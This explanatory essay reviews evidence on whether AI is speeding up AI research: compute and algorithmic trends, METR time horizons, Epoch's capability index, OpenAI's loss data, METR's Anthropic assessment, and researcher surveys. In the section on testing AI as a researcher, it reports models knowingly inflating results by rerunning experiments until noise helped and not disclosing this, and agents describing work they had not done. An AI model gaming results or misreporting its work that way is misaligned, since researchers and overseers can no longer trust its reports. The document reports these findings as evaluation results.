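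That correction is probably too harsh. A company with a huge but fixed stock of chips could still discover a design that works well at that scale, and would get the full benefit immediately. It would miss only the designs that work well at scales it can't reach. Davidson thinks missing these designs could make algorithmic progress much slower on fixed compute. However, METR foresaw no bottlenecks when it examined Anthropic, which he counts as evidence against such a slowdown.

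Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, divided the gains differently. They took a published model recipe and a public training dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because loss is not a fair comparison when the training text varies. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

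Multiplied together, these gains come to about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year, well below the threefold annual gain in Genewein and colleagues' calculation. The experiments' small scale may explain part of the difference, since Gundlach and colleagues also found slow progress in small models. Patel and Han add that much of the research on model design made large training runs possible by preventing them from breaking down or running out of memory. An efficiency figure from small models doesn't include that contribution.

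If data was the main source of progress, the consequences for self-improvement are mixed. An automated researcher might greatly speed up the work of filtering text, since it could try many methods and train a small model to test each one. But filtering a fixed amount of text can bring only limited gains, and Patel and Han did not test whether AI-written text can replace human-written text when it runs out.

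### How long a task AI can complete

A loss of 2.7 doesn't show what work a model can do. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because it measures how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of each task. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If an agent completes 90% of ten-minute tasks and 10% of 24-hour tasks, its time horizon is two hours. This is because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic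 scale, and two hours is twelve times ten minutes and a twelfth of 24 hours.

A two-hour time horizon means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. This doesn't mean the agent could do any two hours of an employee's work, because the tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them, and the people METR times are more like new freelancers than staff who know the project. Requiring a higher success rate can also shorten the horizon a lot. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 14 hours at a 50% success rate but only one hour at 80%.

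In March 2025, METR's first paper on the measure found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) recalculated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. The table gives the doubling times in days.

| Models released since | Original tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period, a rate that multiplies it by 3.6 in a year. After 2024 it doubled every 89 days, which multiplies it by about 17 in a year. These estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. For models released since 2023, changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth, mainly because GPT-4's estimates fell and those for recent models rose.

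Some of the apparent acceleration could come from the time-horizon scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed this easier range between GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which reached 60 minutes in early 2025. But growth stayed fast afterwards, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months.

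Errors in the human completion times seem to affect the trend in time horizons less than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including people's failed attempts raised time horizons by 28 to 47%, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's time horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For instance, METR may have had stronger professionals attempt the harder tasks. They would have finished sooner than typical professionals, making long tasks look too short and AI progress look too slow.

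### Running out of tasks

METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed and timed only five of them, and METR estimated the times for the rest. Testing AI on month-long projects would mean finding projects that a computer can score and paying skilled people to spend months on them, while a new model arrives every few weeks.

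METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

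Tasks that require judgement are more like the work that still holds back automated research, but people have to grade them, which is slow and less consistent. The clean measurements therefore cover the work AI does best. They are also failing as AI approaches the level where detecting an acceleration matters most. If models can already do nearly all the tasks in a test, their scores can hardly rise, however quickly the models improve.

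### Many benchmarks on one scale

Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. As Epoch AI points out, two models that both score 0% or both score 100% could be very different. A benchmark can compare models only during the short period when their scores fall in between.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) solves this by joining benchmarks together, using a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as:

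score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. Suppose an old model has taken only an easy benchmark and a new model only a hard one. If a third model has taken both, its two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, so the old and new models can be compared on the same scale. Epoch AI requires at least four scores for each model and uses more than three dozen benchmarks.

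According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and developers train it with reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis of when progress sped up, Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024 and that time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October.

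AI progress can be linear on this index and exponential on another measure. If the time horizon doubles about four times a year while the index rises 14 points a year, each doubling corresponds to about three and a half points. A change in slope on either measure still needs an explanation.

The 2024 acceleration may not extend to all kinds of work. Epoch AI found it on three measures that consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark that doesn't let models use external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

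### A bend or a jump in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two months after Opus 4.6. On the company's own version of Epoch AI's index, the model looked like six months of progress. Todd describes outside estimates that put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch's index, and he thought it was too early to know whether progress had begun to accelerate.

Todd considered several explanations. The result could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have made an unusually large increase in training compute. Models might have learned general planning skills that would keep making longer tasks possible, or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. He found a fluke or a large training run most plausible.

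Later models could help distinguish these explanations. If the cause was a single large training run, progress should continue from a higher starting point at the old rate. If AI is speeding up research, the rate should increase. We can't tell which is happening from one model, especially since the uncertainty in a single score is large. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro, for example, runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to about six months of progress at the frontier.

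The public indices still showed no change in trend by December. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note that found no break in early 2026 on either Epoch AI's index or METR's own capability index.

A late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong page, separates the public scores by developer and reports that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, as Anthropic's did in late 2025. Each company took the lead after speeding up, so its trend became the industry's trend. But the frontier as a whole sped up only once, by about a factor of two. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) thinks a jump combined with a moderately steeper slope fits Anthropic's internal index well.

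According to public evidence, progress accelerated in 2024 and has stayed fast since. A second acceleration across the industry could have begun unnoticed, because a moderate change takes time to detect with only a few models a year.

### OpenAI's loss record

The most dramatic evidence of a bend in 2026 comes from the losses of OpenAI's base models, a measure that companies used to keep private. Base models have been pretrained but haven't yet had any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the losses on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that modern AI mostly draws on intelligence gained by learning to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the central trend to follow. OpenAI tests its models on its own code, which they haven't seen in training.

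overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If effective compute grows steadily, a scaling law predicts instead that each further reduction will take slightly longer.

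The ratio is large partly because the earlier slope was shallow. If loss had fallen by 0.04 a year before 2026, recent progress would have been only four times as fast. Techkoll gives METR's range as about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. GPT-4's improvement of 0.08 over GPT-3.5 is about as much as the fitted line shows for all of 2022 to 2025.

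The recent fall may be a recovery from a stall in OpenAI's pretraining. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the human research and computing power that had accumulated in the meantime. By the 2020 scaling law, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would increase a thousandfold in three years. This is only a rough check, because the exponent for OpenAI's code could be quite different, but it suggests that catching up could explain a large fall without any help from AI.

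If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but if AI is driving the fall, it should continue or get steeper. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, in part because its loss had kept falling before then. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

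The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that fits more text into each token makes each token harder to predict, so without a correction the change could hide progress before 2026 and exaggerate the later bend. Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

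### What loss leaves out

Kaplan, whose work established the scaling law and who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what makes them useful at science and coding. Large-scale reinforcement learning produced big gains on Epoch AI's index with almost no change in loss.

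*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, that 22-point difference equals more than a year and a half of progress.

Kaplan also objects to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. He argues that a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could spend the time before the next limit finding better training methods. Kaplan's company, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI and has an interest in which measure becomes standard, but o3 still supports his central point.

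Loss and capability also changed pace at different times. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's loss barely moved while the capability index sped up. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly while the index continued in a straight line. According to Techkoll, METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when loss is flat. Reinforcement learning may have driven most of the gains at first, with pretraining contributing more later and the combined pace changing less than the pace of either part.

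Gwern Branwen's objection about GPT-3 also still applies. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Fast, faster and why

The growth of effective compute on its own shows that progress is fast. Time horizons and Epoch AI's index also show that it began accelerating in 2024. OpenAI's pretraining loss shows another acceleration in 2026, but so far this one isn't clear at other companies or outside pretraining.

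People produced fast progress for years by buying chips and improving methods, so speed doesn't show that AI is doing the research. An acceleration doesn't show it either. Reasoning models and reinforcement learning are a good explanation for the one in 2024, and nostalgebraist points out that nobody attributed it to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. In the same comment, nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later acceleration couldn't be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year late.

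AI could be doing a large and growing share of the research even if progress stays on trend. In Jones's equation, even steady growth requires research effort to keep rising. If companies used to increase that effort by hiring people and now increase it by using AI, the trend would look the same.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need the companies' internal records, including how much of the research AI did for each model. METR got access at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

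## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR examined Anthropic's internal records between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Its assessment, published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team spent the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work over eleven weeks on the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which the team used mostly to analyse data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

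Most of the team concluded that in October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that a person or program can grade.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices in the analysis, such as its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The wider range therefore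 better reflects the uncertainty in the estimate, and its lower end would mean hardly any acceleration.

Unreleased models help explain why outsiders did not see a clear change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. METR could also include internal models, dating each one from when most employees got access. With these included, a lasting change of pace looked more likely than a single jump. According to Mowshowitz, the latest internal models raised the estimate from Anthropic's published figure of roughly 1.7 to 1.9.

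When METR included models from all developers, it found that progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. Part of the later increase would then be catching up, and a competitor using equally helpful AI might not double its pace.

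### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring, another possible cause, was probably the biggest. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR calls this figure a guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about AI's share.

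Even if the 80% figure is right, AI by itself has multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7 rather than 2. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes account for 0.2. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7.

For now, AI mostly helps people do research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described early signs that it might soon.

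Outsiders cannot check METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR's conclusions depended on. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed these details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

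Publishing everything might not settle the matter either, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, and that one member of the team had declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. None of this suggests that the main estimate is wrong, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, even though they can examine the case for the acceleration itself, at least in outline.

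### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Researchers' labour is only one input to AI progress, so if AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, it must have multiplied researchers' work by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tried to estimate how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

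Cotra's calculation starts from effective compute. Suppose training compute and algorithms each normally contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units while training compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, so software progress must be three times as fast. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds of the total, software progress must be 2.5 times as fast. She widens this to a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

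METR's figure of 80% would put the answer near the bottom of that range. In the example, AI accounts for 1.6 of the two extra units that algorithms contribute, and other causes account for 0.4. Software would contribute 1.4 units a year without AI and contributes 3 with it, or 2.1 times as much.

Next, Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally. Software progress then depends on the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. The answer depends heavily on the weight of labour:

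| Weight of labour in research | Labour needed to double software progress | Labour needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |
| One half | 4 times | 9 times |
| One third | 8 times | 27 times |

Ho and Whitfill's estimate that compute made up two thirds of OpenAI's research input would put labour at one third. The result also depends on how easily labour can replace compute, and Cotra's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. With equal weights on compute and labour, an elasticity of 0.5 would mean that no amount of extra labour could more than double research effort, so AI could not have tripled software progress. At Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of 2.58, doubling research effort would take about 3.3 times as much labour, and tripling it would take about 5.7 times as much.

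Finally, Cotra argues that faster progress uses up easy ideas faster. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to multiply labour by more and more to keep progress at the new pace. She suggests that after several months AI would have to multiply labour about tenfold, though much more or much less is also plausible.

A rough calculation shows how sensitive this step is. Suppose efficiency used to triple every year and software progress has run at double speed for six months. Efficiency is then 1.7 times what it would have been on the old trend. If r is 1.39, the average Chan and colleagues used, and labour has a weight of one half, researchers now need about 2.2 times as much labour for the same rate of progress. This raises the required uplift from four to roughly nine. If software progress had instead run at three times its old speed, the required uplift would rise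 from nine to about 44. Cotra's figure of ten therefore fits a doubling of the speed of software progress much better than a tripling.

The uncertainty in METR's estimate also grows at every step. With equal weights throughout, an overall pace 1.3 times the old one requires 2.6 times the labour, and a pace 3 times the old one requires 25 times, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra's argument strongly supports the view that AI multiplies labour by more than it multiplies progress, but only weakly supports a labour multiplier of ten.

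Cotra compares ten times the labour to everyone at Anthropic living through ten days for each day that passes outside. A team ten times larger would duplicate work and spend time coordinating, so she doubts that any amount of hiring could have had the same effect.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic employees estimate a larger effect than Cotra does. Brinsa reports that in informal emoji polls on the company's Slack in October, employees said Anthropic's best internal model made their own work about twelve times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

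The match with Cotra's figure is only weak evidence that the polls are accurate. Under her assumptions, and ignoring the extra difficulty of later ideas, 12 times the labour makes software progress about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. If staff exaggerate fourfold, so that the true uplift is 3, overall progress is still 1.4 times as fast. Both figures for overall progress are within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so the polls could be badly wrong and still be consistent with its estimate.

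People can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers were randomly assigned to do some tasks with AI and others without it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Inexperience with the tools was part of the reason, and the models were far weaker than today's, so the trial is no guide to what AI does for researchers now.

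METR tried to repeat the trial with newer models but found that the method was becoming unreliable. METR (2026) reported in February that the trial was missing tasks on which developers expected AI to help a lot, and probably the most enthusiastic AI users too, so it considered its new estimate a likely lower bound. The trial needs people who are willing to work without AI, and they become harder to find as AI becomes more useful. Lower pay may also have kept some developers away, since METR offered $50 an hour instead of $150.

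Surveys avoid this problem but again rely on self-reports. METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In March, staff reported a median fourfold increase in their output. The rise from 4 to 12 times by October probably reflects a real improvement in the models, but the two figures come from different questions and should not be read as a trend.

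### What the code figures measure

Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This shows that engineers trust AI with nearly all routine programming, but it is weak evidence about the pace of research. An engineer may have specified every detail of the code or barely looked at it, and some of the code may be for tools that nobody needed. The share also can't rise much further, so it will soon stop reflecting improvements.

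The amount of code is more informative. Kwa analysed an earlier Anthropic figure, that contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In his simplest model:

labour uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI doesn't help with the rest of their work, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

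The uplift barely depends on whether coding and other research work are complements or substitutes. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 as the elasticity of substitution between them varies from 0.5 to 2. If they are complements, researchers move their time from coding to other tasks, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If they are substitutes, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller gain in speed explains the same increase.

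With more recent figures, the estimated uplift depends heavily on the elasticity. According to the October filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. The square root of 45 is about 6.7, but Kwa's fuller model gives about 3.7 with an elasticity of 0.5 and about 12 with an elasticity of 2. The lower figure is hard to believe because it would require AI to have made coding more than 500 times as fast. Even so, a 45-fold increase in code is not enough to derive a precise uplift.

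AI may also use more lines of code to do the same thing. Kwa estimates very roughly from the 2025 trial that developers with AI wrote 1.83 times as much code per task. Adjusting for this reduces 2.8 to about 2.1, and 6.7 to about 5. Other code does something new but is nearly worthless, such as a program one of his colleagues might write to diagram a project's tasks. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone in the second quarter. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

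Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The company used its own models to rate the work, and people supervised it. The increase is large, though the exact share may depend on how the models applied the term "led".

Claude leads about 26% of the work, which isn't enough to explain a doubling of progress. Even if Claude did that share instantly and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times. Any larger gain has to come mostly from people using AI to work faster on the research they still lead. This fits METR's finding that AI mostly assists people and rarely works alone on the most important parts of training.

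### Testing AI as a researcher

Researchers can also give AI a problem and see how well it does. Three recent tests of this kind give very different impressions.

The most favourable study, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), separated choosing experiments from running them. The model under test decided what to try and what to conclude from the results. A second model, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each of the eight tasks, such as selecting training data or adapting an existing model, allowed up to 40 hours on one high-end Nvidia chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding model but had no other AI help with their decisions. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

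Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as these experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that ratio, it would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took an expert all 40. It also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The models' final scores, measured relative to the experts', show no such acceleration and have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. AI now reaches good human results much sooner, which is compatible with this steady growth if progress on a task slows late in a run. A model that finishes slightly ahead of the expert may then have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that give quick, clear feedback, unlike much frontier research.

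In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report Epoch AI's test of whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a new method for the later stages of training. Each model got 3,000 hours of chip time. Epoch compared their methods with a recent one developed by humans, which neither model had seen and in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method seemed to achieve 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower, and Epoch lowered the figure to 15% after correcting for this. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

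Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score, and their reasoning shows that they did so knowingly. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. If a researcher has to check everything an AI reports, the AI saves much less time.

Epoch's test set a high standard, because published methods are the ones that worked, and most human attempts to invent one probably never reach publication. A human team with the same chips and no knowledge of the answer might have failed too. But two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method during training and still could not match it. Inventing ideas is therefore not AI's only weakness, since these models also struggled to make a known idea work.

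In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for chips. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results as if reviewing for a conference, and gave overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, then rejected them based on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never fundamentally changed direction, and finished early with more than half of their model budget unspent. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and none was accepted. The reviewers found many of the faults the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated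 one experiment with a different model and its own software tools, nearly all the same failures occurred.

Other tests of open-ended work gave similar results. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at American national laboratories contributed unpublished ideas for following up existing papers, and nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agents described work they had not done or reported numbers that did not match their own records. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time. *TASTE* measures agreement, so a model with unusual but better judgement would also score badly.

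### How all of this can be true

AI does best when someone else has chosen the problem and a score shows whether an attempt worked. TasteVal provides both the problem and the score. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a question but left them to decide what would count as a good answer, and the agents decided badly. At Anthropic, people can make that decision and give AI the parts of the work it does well. A company can therefore benefit greatly from agents that would fail as independent researchers.

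METR's main measure also favours the work AI does best, because the index mostly covers well-specified tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither of the top two models on Epoch's index met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Anthropic could be doubling its rate of progress on the index while its models' judgement improves more slowly.

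Timing explains some of the differences too. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' main experiment ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which TasteVal used only to write the code. Anthropic's researchers also use models that nobody outside the company has tested. If the efficiency of choosing experiments really doubles every three months, a result from the summer is already out of date. But several models fail on open-ended questions, so timing alone probably does not explain those failures.

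These tests are somewhat hard to reconcile with a tenfold labour uplift. If research consisted of a fixed list of tasks, a fourfold uplift would require AI to remove three quarters of the time people spend on them, and a tenfold uplift nine tenths. That is hard to believe if people still have to choose the questions, check the results and recognise dead ends. Researchers can avoid this limit by working differently. A person who once spent a week deciding which experiment was worth the trouble can now run ten and see which works, so easier implementation replaces some of the judgement. The researcher who no longer skips experiments told METR something similar.

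An uplift of four or five is easier to reconcile with the tests than one of ten. It also matches the lower part of Cotra's range and the rough estimate from the amount of code, although all these estimates depend on an uncertain split between labour and other inputs. If ideas become harder to find as quickly as the calculation above assumes, this uplift could not sustain the doubled pace for long, and AI would have to keep improving just to prevent a slowdown.

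### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's description of the version in effect since July, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly be due to AI rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

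In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below twofold, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed twofold. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

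In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

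Anthropic has therefore not conceded that AI has already doubled its pace, and the evidence is consistent with that position. If METR's own guess about AI's share is right, AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7. The policy also measures against the fastest earlier period, while METR's baseline may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's fastest earlier pace was 1.2 times that baseline, METR's acceleration of 1.9 times becomes about 1.6. But the threshold also counts expected progress, and a company whose pace is approaching double while its models take over more of the research has little reason to expect the pace to stay below double.

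For people outside Anthropic, when they learn of a speedup matters as much as its exact size. If the July models had crossed the threshold, the public learned of it almost four months later. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made nearly eight months' progress in that time.

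## How have forecasts of human-level and superhuman AI moved?

Anthropic's announcement that it had met its threshold was partly a forecast, because it was based on what the company expected from future models. Several well-known forecasters revised their own dates in the same weeks, mostly to earlier ones. These dates are hard to compare because people who name the same year may mean different milestones, and many of the earliest dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development.

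### Thirteen years closer in one year

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about human-level AI since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The corresponding year was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey.

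ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, and the expected date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. Both surveys also asked about the same 32 specific tasks, which are steps towards human-level AI. The expected dates for these moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks they moved later. This difference suggests that many answers about human-level AI were little more than impressions.

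The wording of the questions affected the forecasts more than anything that happened that year. Some respondents were asked when machines could do every occupation, instead of every task, and their combined answer was 2116, which was 69 years later than the date for tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do all tasks should be able to do all occupations. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap. One possibility they raise is that the occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and that thinking through examples changed people's expectations.

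Another difference in wording also changed the forecasts. Some respondents were given future years and estimated how likely the milestone was by each, while others were given probabilities and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. On the task question, the 50% point was 34 years away for respondents given years and 17 for those given probabilities. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

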